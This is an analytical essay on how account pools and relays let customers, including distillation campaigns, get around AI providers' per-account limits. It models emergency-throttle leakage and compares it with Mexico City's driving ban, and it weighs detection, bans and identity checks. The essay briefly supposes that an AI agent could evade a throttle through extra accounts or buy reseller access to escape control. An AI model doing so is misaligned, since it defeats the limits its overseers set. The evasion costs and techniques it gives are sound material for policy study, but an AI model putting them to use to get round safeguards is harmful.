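Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. At the lowest standard tier for Claude Fable 5.2, which allows 4,000 requests a minute, an account could send that many in ten seconds. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the output limit of 100,000 tokens a minute would stretch this to about 13 minutes. Even if the provider cut that limit to a hundredth, the account could finish within a day. A per-account limit would therefore barely slow such a campaign, although some accounts were much busier than average. Moonshot's accounts must have averaged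 at least 3,400 exchanges each if there were fewer than a thousand of them.

The campaigns in Anthropic's September report show the same pattern over known periods:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
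| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

The Zhipu row covers only exchanges that passed through one part of the company's operation. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If they all came from the 273 accounts, that would be about 1,100 per account per day.

Even at its peak, Alibaba averaged about 36 exchanges an hour per account. If each contained 100,000 tokens of input, the lowest tier's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute would allow 300 an hour. The provider would have to cut that limit to about an eighth of its size before it slowed an average account in the pool.

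Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, over nine times the February total for all three laboratories. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the defences Anthropic described in February did not end the practice.

These figures all come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organisation RAND, quoted in TechInformed, suggested that Anthropic may have timed its publication to strengthen the case against selling China more chips. All three laboratories were among the companies that did not immediately respond to the US agencies' similar accusations in September. China's commerce ministry had already rejected a related charge over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation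 is widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

### How fast a pool refills

A pool loses accounts to bans and gains them from its suppliers. If both rates hold steady, it settles at a size given by Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

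accounts in the pool = new accounts per day × average account life in days

If accounts last ten days on average, an operator needs 2,000 new ones a day to maintain a pool of 20,000. If the provider cuts the average to five days, the same supply supports only 10,000 accounts, and the operator needs 4,000 new ones a day to get back to 20,000.

Accounts also cost more per day of use when they don't last as long. A $10 account costs $1 a day if it lasts ten days, but $10 a day if it lasts only one. At some point the operator can no longer resell an account's allowance for more than the account costs, and the pool shrinks even if suppliers have plenty of accounts to sell.

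A pool's maximum daily use is its number of accounts times the daily limit on each. If the provider halves both that limit and the average life of an account during a throttle, the pool's capacity falls to a quarter, unless the operator buys new accounts faster.

Anthropic now bans distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they start a campaign, according to an October statement that Khilar quotes. If accounts lasted two hours on average, 2,000 new accounts a day would support a pool of only about 170, and a pool of 20,000 would need 240,000 new accounts a day. But the two hours are counted from the start of the campaign, and they apply to accounts that Anthropic recognises as distilling. A relay that serves ordinary programmers may never trigger the same alarm. An account at the lowest tier's output limit could also produce 12 million tokens in two hours, so a low starting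 limit for new customers helps even when bans are fast.

Operators can also keep accounts in reserve. Alibaba used two main pools, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. At 2,000 new accounts a day, replacing 5,000 would have taken two and a half days. The formula gives the pool size an operator can sustain over time, but how well the pool survives a sudden wave of bans depends on the reserve. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all at once. This can be difficult because different customers use the same relays. For example, some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

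Companies can get some training data without using an account that a provider could ban. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This supports the claim, which Qian could not verify, that companies buy relays' logs.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that data is tokens of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic now makes harder to extract. This reduction doesn't show that distillers have fewer accounts or use less computing. A relay customer who only wants working code would hardly notice the change.

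### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than farmed accounts, because honest customers are so much more numerous. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1 percent, or 100,000, are farmed. Its detector catches 90 percent of the farmed accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones:

- Farmed accounts flagged: 100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000
- Honest accounts flagged: 99,900,000 × 0.001 = 99,900

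More than half of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers. If 1 percent of all accounts were farmed, the same detector would flag 900,000 farmed accounts and 99,000 honest ones, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. It therefore makes sense to apply a detector to groups where farming is common, such as new trial accounts, rather than to everyone.

Requiring two signals would help even more if they were independent. Two detectors as good as this one would then flag 81,000 farmed accounts and only about 100 honest ones. But signals are rarely independent. A firm whose staff share a network address probably also pays for their accounts with one card, and its software may send requests on a common schedule, so honest accounts can trigger several signals at once.

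Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its October classifiers below 0.1 percent. A false-positive rate is normally the share of honest cases that a test flags, so even a low rate can affect many people. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the system can block legitimate requests and still charge for them.

Providers can also hide a penalty from the customer. The three US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal.

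One apparent mistake became public in November 2026, though nobody has verified it. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts an anonymous Hacker News post by someone whose firm Anthropic had allegedly accused of distillation. According to the post, the firm had 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the firm trained no models and suspected that its automated tests, which ran whenever staff changed their AI settings, had triggered the accusation. This explanation is plausible because such tests would send the same prompts repeatedly. The poster did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later.

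### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). That was almost eight times the 1.45 million bans it reported for the second half of 2025. It had banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not publish how many of the accounts were farmed. Its help page lists repeated usage policy violations, sign-up from an unsupported location and terms of service breaches as grounds for a ban. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or more users.

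Customers filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about 3.5 for every 100 bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11 percent of the appeals, up from about 3 percent in the previous half-year, when it overturned 1,700 of 52,000. The higher rate suggests that Anthropic wrongly banned more users, although it may also have reviewed appeals more generously.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.37 percent of all bans, which probably understates the error rate. Many people who lose a free account probably don't appeal, and some honest appeals may fail. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as those Anthropic reviewed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because honest customers have more reason to appeal than account farmers do.

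Appeals would correct mistakes slowly in an emergency. About 2,200 arrived each day in early 2026. If the 99,900 honest customers in the example all appealed at once, they would add 45 days' worth of cases at that rate, and a short throttle might end before many of them got an answer. A provider could instead slow the flagged accounts until their owners verify their identity. Anthropic already requires identity verification for some accounts it suspects of resale or of operating from unsupported countries, and bans those that fail.

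### Sharing indicators between companies

A pool can include accounts with several providers, each of which sees only the accounts it hosts. Companies can help each other recognise the same operator by sharing *indicators*, which are identifying details such as network addresses. A card or address that looks ordinary to one provider may already appear in another's records of banned accounts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes rules for exchanging information about suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators of their activity. Anthropic also sends indicators to cloud companies and the authorities. Lists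 from outside researchers, such as Team Cymru's list of relay addresses, can add to these indicators.

The clearest result so far is better attribution. Reports from other companies helped Anthropic identify some of the laboratories in February. Anthropic also found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio got access through Chinese relays and used other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic banned its accounts and passed its findings to the other developers. But Anthropic's descriptions of this case and of distillation don't include the number of accounts that other companies closed as a result.

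Zhipu's behaviour shows why one company's defences aren't enough. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

Legal uncertainty may limit what information competitors share. The Slop, a minor news site, reports that the companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows and would welcome clearer direction from the US government. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to share government information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to Security Management.

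The speed of sharing matters as much as permission to share. A list of accounts that reaches another company after one day is still mostly current if accounts last ten days, but nearly all of them will already be closed if accounts last two hours. Indicators that an operator reuses, such as a payment card or a group of servers, stay useful for longer because they can also identify the accounts that replace the banned ones.

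## How much of an emergency throttle would leak

The number of accounts a pool has available in an emergency depends on how fast the provider closes linked accounts and how fast suppliers replace them. A short formula estimates leakage from that number.

### A formula for leakage

Suppose a provider's normal use is 1 and every account normally uses its full allowance. In an emergency, the provider cuts each account's limit to a fraction f of normal. If nobody gets around the limit, use falls from 1 to f, so the intended cut is 1 − f.

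People with pooled accounts make up a share s of normal use. If they multiply their accounts by k, their combined allowance becomes kf times what it was before the emergency. Assume they want only as much as they used before. They then get back to min(1, kf) of their normal use, meaning the smaller of 1 and kf, while everyone else gets f. Total use is:

(1 − s)f + s × min(1, kf)

This is s(min(1, kf) − f) more than the provider intended. Dividing the excess by the intended cut gives:

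leakage = s(min(1, kf) − f) ÷ (1 − f)

Leakage never exceeds s because min(1, kf) is at most 1. Customers who obey the limit add no leakage, and those who evade it can recover at most what they lost.

Suppose the provider cuts limits to a tenth, so f = 0.1. Pooled users who have ten times as many accounts recover all their use, and leakage equals s. With fewer accounts they recover less:

| Share of use in pools (s) | Leakage if k = 2 | Leakage if k = 5 | Leakage if k = 10 | Total use if k = 10 |
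|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2% | 11.8% of normal |
| 10% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 10% | 19% of normal |
| 30% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 30% | 37% of normal |

The three values of s are scenarios, not estimates. Only one relay cluster's traffic has been measured, and at an illustrative price it was worth at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Nobody knows the share for all relays together.

Leakage that sounds small can still be large compared with the use the throttle is meant to allow. In the 10 percent scenario, total use ends up at 19 percent of normal, almost twice the intended level. If the throttle is supposed to cut AI activity to what people can supervise, they would have nearly twice as much to supervise as planned.

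### Most accounts have allowance to spare

The formula assumes that everyone normally uses their full allowance, but a few customers often account for most of the use. *ServeGen* (2025) analyzed traffic from a working AI service and found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests. Some of these clients may be businesses with many users.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.1 billion requests from about 315,000 users of the hosting service Chutes. Most users sent relatively few requests, but a small number sent very many, to a wide range of models. The paper suggests that some of these heavy users are automated applications or proxy services. Many accounts using one popular model became active at the same moments, possibly because someone was already spreading traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

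Use seems to be spread more evenly inside a single organisation. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a system that clinical staff use to search patient records. The most intensive fifth of its users accounted for 62 percent of the tokens. Anthropic says that companies using Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of about $13 per developer per working day, and that 90 percent of developers stay below $30.

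A modest cut therefore affects few people. In March 2026, Anthropic made its five-hour allowances run out faster during busy weekday hours. PiunikaWeb reported an employee's estimate that about 7 percent of users, and only about 2 percent of those on the largest plan, would reach limits they would not have reached before.

This changes the formula, because a cut that doesn't affect light users removes less use. Let h be the share of normal use that comes from customers at their limit. If everyone else stays below even the reduced limit, the cut removes h(1 − f) instead of 1 − f, and leakage becomes:

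s(min(1, kf) − f) ÷ h(1 − f)

Leakage can now exceed s, up to a maximum of s/h. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 customers, 40 of the 100 heavy users got around a halved limit. Those 40 accounted for only 21 percent of normal use, but leakage was 40 percent because all 100 heavy users together accounted for 53 percent.

Even if nobody got around it, the throttle would cut total use by less than it cut the limit. If the provider in this example cut each user's limit by 90 percent, the 900 light users could still use their 10 units each. Total use would fall by only 47 percent, from 19,000 units to 10,000.

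Light users' idle allowance, which relays can buy, is a second source of leakage. The amount that leaks depends on the average share of the allowance that accounts normally use, which in the example is 19 units out of 100. If the lowered limit is at least 19 units, the 1,000 accounts together can still cover all 19,000 units of normal use, so perfect sharing would undo the whole cut. If the limit is below 19 units, sharing can undo only part of the cut.

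A provider that wants to stop idle allowance from leaking therefore has to cut the limit below average use, and some limits are so high that the cut would have to be very deep. The health-record system processed 84.5 billion tokens for about $124,000, or $1.47 per million. At that price, the $13 a day that the average Claude Code developer spends buys about 9 million tokens. Anthropic's lowest standard tier for Claude Fable 5.2 allows 500,000 input tokens a minute, or 720 million a day. A developer with a separate organization would use just over 1 percent of that. Even if the limit were cut to a tenth, the developer would still have about eight times the allowance they need, although the lower limit might slow their work in the busiest minutes.

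The same tier has a spending cap of $500 a month. The average Claude Code developer costs between $150 and $250 a month, so cutting the cap to $50 would restrict that developer immediately and leave nothing to resell. The calculation is rough, since prices differ between models and most organizations have more than one developer. But it suggests that lowering spending caps would leak less than lowering rate limits by the same proportion.

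### When more users turn to resellers

So far, s has stayed fixed, but a throttle gives ordinary customers a reason to buy resold access. Suppose pools carry 2 percent of use when the emergency begins, and customers who account for a tenth of the remaining 98 percent then switch to relays. The share s rises to 11.8 percent, and the maximum leak under the original formula rises with it.

Whether the relays could serve these customers depends on the supply of accounts. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, all normally used in full, and cuts limits to a tenth. To restore their own use completely, pooled users need nine new accounts for each one they had:

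- If s is 2 percent, they need 180,000 new accounts.
- If s is 10 percent, they need 900,000.
- If s is 30 percent, they need 2.7 million, almost three times as many accounts as the provider had to begin with.

The 30 percent scenario therefore requires far more than a large number of willing buyers. When accounts are the bottleneck, demand drops out of the calculation altogether. Each new account adds f of a normal account's use, and the throttle removes 1 − f from each of the N existing accounts. If suppliers can deliver A new accounts:

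leakage = Af ÷ N(1 − f)

With 1 million existing accounts and 100,000 new ones, leakage is 10 percent if the provider halves its limits but only 1.1 percent if it cuts them to a tenth. These percentages hold until pooled users have recovered all the usage they lost. Pools also have to keep replacing the accounts they lose to bans.

The relay's cost per token rises too, as it did for the relay that split a subscription. If the throttle cut each account's limit to a tenth, a relay that could just break even at a tenth of the official price would have to charge the full price. Some customers might pay that or more, because the provider would no longer sell them the extra tokens at any price.

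### The first hours and the later weeks

At the start of a throttle, pool operators have only the accounts they already hold. Suppose pools carry 2 percent of use and keep one account in reserve for each active one. They can double their active accounts at once, so k is 2 and leakage is 0.2 percent. If the pools' share of use, s, has grown to 11.8 percent some weeks later and suppliers have raised k to 10, leakage is 11.8 percent, more than fifty times as much. These numbers are invented, but leakage probably does grow over time, because new pools take time to build, while software can switch to an unthrottled provider within seconds.

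The closest measured case with AI is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an organisation on their profile were about half as likely as usual to publish a software release. Over the next three business days, the last the study covered, the difference was no longer detectable. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, software for anonymous browsing.

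Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a halving of output, which overstates the result, because releases are rare and they found no significant change in the developers' total activity or in the work of those who listed no organisation. They also suggest that the dip came partly from the time people spent getting around the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller effect, an 8.7 percent fall in productivity, and covers only the first week because developers may have gotten around the ban after that. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version of the first study, the effects again fade towards the end of the period.

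Nobody observed how much these developers used ChatGPT during the ban, and some may have recovered by working without it. Evading the ban was also easier than evading a throttle would be, because Italians who already had accounts only had to appear to be in another country, while throttled customers would have to find more allowance. The Italian case is therefore evidence that people look for a workaround within days, but weaker evidence that pools could grow as quickly.

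Regional restrictions show how much access can leak over months. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used distinctive words such as "delve" to estimate how many preprints, research papers posted before peer review, contained text from ChatGPT. By August 2023 the share was about 12.6 percent, and use was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI restricted access than elsewhere. Scientists who don't write in English every day have more use for such a tool, so demand in the restricted countries might have been even higher without the restrictions. But use was also higher in the restricted countries when the comparison covered only Asian countries where English isn't an official language.

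By that measure, the restriction had almost no visible effect. But the measure counts papers, and polishing an abstract takes few tokens, so one account could serve a whole department, or a co-author abroad could do the work. A restriction can reduce the number of tokens people use even if it doesn't stop them from using the model.

### Total caps and withdrawals

Under a total cap, extra accounts only change who gets served, but honest customers can lose a lot of service that way.

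Suppose 1,000 accounts normally use 100 units a day each, and people with pooled accounts hold 100 of them. The provider caps total use at 10,000 units and divides it equally among accounts, which gives each account 10 units. The pooled users then expand from 100 accounts to 1,000. There are now 1,900 accounts, and each gets 5.3 units:

| | Pooled users | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
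| Either form of cut, before the pools grow | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit of 10 units per account, after the pools grow | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| Total cap of 10,000 units, after the pools grow | 5,263 | 4,737 | 10,000 |

Under the per-account limit, evasion harms the public because total AI use is almost twice what the provider intended. A total cap prevents that excess, but evasion then deprives honest customers of nearly half the service they had left. A provider could get the same result by lowering the per-account limit from 10 units to 5.3, but it would have to know how many accounts the pools had added, whereas a total cap adjusts automatically.

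The provider could protect honest customers by dividing capacity according to each account's use before the emergency. Accounts opened after it began would get nothing, so farming them would be pointless. But the pools' older accounts would keep their share, and a firm that had just moved from another provider would be shut out.

Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, leaks the least of the three cuts, because users gain nothing from extra accounts unless another company still sells the model. But a withdrawal also cuts off the hospitals and emergency services that a throttle could exempt.

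### Adding the other providers

Work that customers move to unthrottled providers adds a second term to the estimate. As before, C is the use that the throttle would remove if nobody evaded it, and S is the other providers' spare capacity. Let g be the fraction of the work that their models can do well enough, and P the leakage through pooled accounts. After pooling, a share 1 − P of the cut is still in force, so:

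total leakage ≤ P + min(g(1 − P), S/C)

Suppose other models can do 80 percent of the work. If unthrottled providers have room for only a fifth of the removed use, at most 22 percent can leak when P is 2 percent, and at most 50 percent when P is 30 percent. If they have ample room, those maximums rise to about 80 percent and 86 percent. The size of the account pools therefore hardly matters when other providers have plenty of spare capacity. It matters most when all the large providers throttle together or have no capacity left.

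Competitors have a commercial reason to take in each other's throttled customers. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw a chance in May to attract heavy users to its coding agent after Anthropic put outside agent tools on a separate monthly credit. In a declared emergency, providers might agree not to do this, or a government might forbid it.

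### One determined user

All these figures are averages over a provider's customers. Leakage for one determined customer can be close to 100 percent even when the average is 2 percent.

Suppose someone normally uses 100 units a day and has a task that takes 1,000 units, or ten days. Throttling each account to 10 units a day would stretch the task to 100 days, but nine extra accounts would bring it back to ten. At the average US price in the Cambridge index, nine phone verification codes cost $2.34. If each account also needs a $200 monthly subscription, the extra accounts cost $1,800 a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a criminal group or a company. Ten accounts are far harder to notice than a pool of 20,000. A relay customer would not need to open the extra accounts.

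An AI agent could regain its lost usage in the same way if its operator gave it keys for several accounts or providers. This could happen without the agent trying to escape control, because some agent software already switches providers when it reaches a limit. An agent that was trying to escape control and had money could in principle buy access from a reseller, as a person would.

People in the middle of an attack have more reason to look for extra accounts than people drafting emails, so the customers who evade a throttle are unlikely to be a random sample. Even if the average evasion rate is low, many of the users the provider most wants to slow down could still get around the throttle.

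Which figure matters depends on the emergency. If too many AI systems are interacting for people to supervise them, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, the danger comes from their total activity, so the figure to use is average leakage. A throttle that leaked 10 percent could still give people much of the time they needed.

If the danger comes from one group or one agent, the average is almost useless for judging the risk. In the scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a campaign to destabilise a small country might need only a tiny share of a provider's capacity. Mass-produced misinformation is an intermediate case, since fewer outputs would limit the harm, but a few well-supplied producers might account for most of that harm.

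Even a throttle with no leakage does little against a user who needs only a few answers. A user limited to 10 units a day can finish a 10-unit task on the first day. A provider has to counter that kind of danger by banning the user, blocking the requests or withdrawing the model.

### Mexico City's driving ban

In November 1989, Mexico City introduced a similar rule for cars, banning most drivers from using their cars one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the licence plate. Cars with plates ending in 5 or 6, for example, had to stay off the roads on Mondays. The ban applied to 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 a day. It restricted each car rather than each driver, much as a per-account limit restricts each account rather than each user, so a household with two cars banned on different days could drive every day.

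*The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, by the economist Lucas Davis (2008), used hourly readings from pollution monitors and found no evidence that the ban had reduced any pollutant. Other data suggested that the ban had increased the number of vehicles in circulation and shifted the mix towards more polluting ones. According to the website Resources, most of the additional vehicles were used cars from other parts of the country.

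Almost all drivers obeyed the rule, and the leakage came from legal ways around it. Police could spot offenders easily, impounded their cars for 48 hours and imposed heavy fines.

Gallego, Montero and Salas (2013), in *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use*, measured driving by carbon monoxide, which comes almost entirely from vehicles. Rush-hour carbon monoxide fell by 13 percent in the first month of the ban, but after about a year it was 11 percent above its original level. Davis found no improvement even at the start, so the early success is in doubt, but both studies found that the ban failed in the longer run.

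As a rough comparison with the formula, banning each car on one weekday in five corresponds to f = 0.8, an intended cut of 20 percent. If carbon monoxide tracks driving exactly, a fall of 13 percent means that 35 percent of the cut leaked in the first month. A rise of 11 percent means leakage of 155 percent, which is impossible under the formula's assumption that people who get around a limit want only their old level of use. But a household that buys a second car to cover one day can also use it on four weekdays and at weekends. Weekend carbon monoxide, which the ban did not target, rose by about 20 percent in the long run. Some of the increase in carbon monoxide probably came from dirtier cars rather than more driving, so 155 percent is probably too high.

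An AI throttle could have the same side effect. A firm that opens accounts with three more providers during an emergency may keep using them afterwards, and a pool of accounts that grew tenfold would have ten times its old capacity once limits returned to normal.

The differences between neighbourhoods also fit the earlier reasoning about idle allowance. Gallego and colleagues found the largest swings in middle-income areas, where households were most likely to buy a second car. In one such district, rush-hour carbon monoxide first fell by 18 percent and then rose to 20 percent above its original level. Richer households already had enough cars to cope, so the ban had little effect on them even at first. Few poor households had a car, and those that did could not afford another. Gallego and colleagues calculate that only a small fraction of households bought an extra car, mostly ones that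 had already been close to buying it. A few evaders can thus undo the effect of a limit while it still restricts everyone else.

Taxis were the equivalent of an unthrottled provider. Drivers could easily switch to them on their banned day because the city had about one taxi for every 100 residents, compared with one for every 600 in New York.

In July 2008, the city extended the ban to Saturdays, with each car off the road for about one Saturday a month. Officials had a forecast that Saturday vehicle emissions would fall by 17 percent for carbon monoxide and 16 percent for nitrogen oxides. Davis (2017), in *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City*, found almost no change in eight pollutants, with carbon monoxide falling by 2.8 percent at most. Bus and light rail ridership did not rise either. Drivers don't need a second car to cover one Saturday a month, and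 Davis thinks they took taxis or got lifts from family and friends.

Researchers still disagree about how much second cars explain. One comparison found that vehicle registrations grew no faster in Mexico City after the original ban than in the rest of the country. Similar bans elsewhere have had mixed results, and about half of 40 published evaluations found less pollution or congestion. Studies of Beijing, where residents must win a lottery to buy a car, have mostly found an improvement, as the formula would predict for a city that keeps k close to 1.

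Mexico City's driving ban differs from an AI throttle in several ways. A second car costs far more than a second account and takes longer to get, so AI users would probably adjust in much less than the year that drivers needed. But one extra car was enough to get around a ban on driving one day in five, while a user throttled to a tenth of normal usage would need nine extra accounts to restore it. The driving ban also became permanent, which gave households time to recover the price of a car. People would have less reason to get extra accounts for an emergency they expected to end within weeks.

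An AI provider can also refuse or close a second account if it knows that both accounts belong to the same person, whereas Mexico City could not take away a legally bought second car.

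## Checking who is behind an account

Recognising a person's second account takes two checks. *Identity verification* checks that an account holder is the real person or firm they say they are. A *uniqueness check* establishes that a verified person does not already hold another account. Most checks AI companies make today are identity checks, ranging from a texted code to a company's registration papers.

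### Phone numbers and payment cards

A phone code proves that someone can receive texts at a number, but not who they are. The check takes honest customers a minute, although those with only a landline or an internet-based number can't pass OpenAI's version. Creating a false account costs little more than buying the code, which averages $0.26 for a US number.

A payment card is better evidence, because the bank that issued it usually had to identify the holder. But the AI provider doesn't see the bank's records, and one person can hold several cards. Requiring a card also shuts out honest customers who don't have one that works abroad. Someone farming accounts can use a new card, with enough money for the first charges, or a stolen card, which takes almost no money.

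### Documents and selfies

A stronger check compares a government document with a live picture of the person holding it. It gives good evidence that the document is genuine and that its owner was in front of the camera, but it doesn't prove who will use the account or which country the owner lives in.

Anthropic began asking some Claude customers for a document and a selfie in April 2026. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) describes a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude's coding agent the week the policy appeared. The co-founder did not know whether the policy was the cause.

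According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers need an original passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper ones. The check usually takes under five minutes, and customers who fail can try again. Persona Identities, an identity-checking company, runs the process and keeps the images. Anthropic can look at them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but does not store copies.

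Anthropic then rewrote its privacy policy to cover this data. It published the new version on June 8, and the changes took effect on July 8, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. ThePrint reports that the company may now collect an image of the document, its number, the holder's date of birth, a photo or video of the holder, and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements computed from the face). The policy applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans (Anthropic, 2026). Team, Enterprise and API customers have separate terms, so the policy doesn't show how Anthropic checks the API accounts in a relay's pool.

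An Anthropic spokesperson said that the ID requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page describes a broader group that also includes customers who want certain capabilities and customers who come up in routine checks of the platform.

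In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a status that lets API customers use its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reports that to get it, someone at the organization has to show a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports, that one ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, and that not every organization qualifies. OpenAI may refuse an applicant whose selfie doesn't match the ID or whose details don't match the organization's. The company may also ask individual users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

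Advertised prices for passing a document check with another person's papers start at around $50, nearly 200 times the price of a US phone verification code.

### Business registration

A registration number shows that a company is listed in some country's records. If those records name the owners, a provider can also use them to apply rules like Anthropic's ban on firms controlled from unsupported regions. To do that, it has to trace the ownership through every holding company, and public registers differ greatly in what they record.

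This check is mostly paperwork for an established firm, but it can completely block a hobbyist, a student or a developer who works alone.

Registering a company costs tens to hundreds of dollars in many countries, so a fake business account usually costs more than a fake personal one. But the business account can also be worth far more, because businesses can get larger limits and start-up credits. A person can legally own many companies, so a provider that wanted to limit each owner to one allowance would have to count owners instead of companies.

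### Why a verified person can still hold many accounts

If a provider checked every customer's passport but didn't record which passports it had seen, one person could open a thousand accounts with their own passport. The checks would help the provider hold that person responsible for misuse, but would not limit how many accounts they could open.

OpenAI's 90-day rule is a limited uniqueness check. It slows one person down without setting a final limit, since the same ID can verify about four organizations a year. For a pool operator, even that makes a large difference. In the earlier example, a pool of 20,000 accounts that each last ten days needs 2,000 new accounts a day. If every one had to pass a document check, the number of people the operator needed would depend on the rule about reuse:

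| Rule for each ID | People needed to keep the pool going |
|---|---|
| No limit on reuse | 1 |
| One account every 90 days | 180,000, used in rotation |
| One account ever | 730,000 new people a year |

The second and third rules would have the same effect during a month-long throttle, because each ID could add only one account. A provider could therefore get most of the emergency benefit from a waiting period, which is easier on an honest customer who closes one account and later opens another.

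Anthropic's help page mentions no limit on how many accounts one document may verify. Anthropic also accepts several kinds of document. A provider that did the same and recorded only document numbers might let one person verify three separate accounts with a passport, a driver's licence and an identity card.

Comparing faces would catch that, but it is much harder than checking one face against one document. The provider would have to compare each new selfie with those of all its existing customers. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, and the provider already has 100 million customers, each new customer will on average match 10,000 strangers:

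100,000,000 customers × 1/10,000 = 10,000 false matches

The software would have to confuse strangers only once in a billion comparisons to bring the average down to one false match for every ten new customers. A provider can narrow the search, for example by comparing only people with the same date of birth, but then it has to trust the date on the document.

A uniqueness check also works only across systems that share its records. Even if every provider, cloud company and aggregator checked perfectly, a customer could still have a separate allowance with each.

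### How often the checks fail

In a document check, software has to decide whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows the same person, and whether the face on camera is live or an imitation. Each decision can be too lenient, which lets impostors through, or too strict, which shuts out honest customers.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested these decisions separately in a series of demonstrations of remote identity technology and found that commercial products varied widely. So a buyer can't judge one product by the industry average.

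NIST, the US standards agency, sets minimum accuracy levels for identity checks in its digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025. Face comparison must wrongly match strangers no more than once in 10,000 tries and wrongly reject the right person no more than once in 100. The standard for automated document checks is much looser, allowing software to accept up to one in ten forgeries and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. At that limit, someone with three independent tries would get a forgery accepted 27 percent of the time, so a provider that lets honest customers retry also has to limit the number of attempts.

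In the best-known test on ordinary people, the US General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, tried five commercial products on 3,991 people and published the results in 2024. One product treated demographic groups equally but rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. The study tested the whole process, including people's own phones and documents, which may explain why its error rates were much higher than NIST's limit for face comparison alone.

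At 10.5 percent, a check of all 100 million customers of a large provider would wrongly reject 10.5 million on the first attempt. Retries would reduce the number, but more slowly than if each attempt were independent, because a person with a worn document or an old phone has the same problem each time. Checking only flagged accounts would wrongly reject far fewer people. Of the 99,900 honest customers whom the detector in the earlier example flagged by mistake, about 10,500 would fail the check, while an automatic ban would have shut out all of them.

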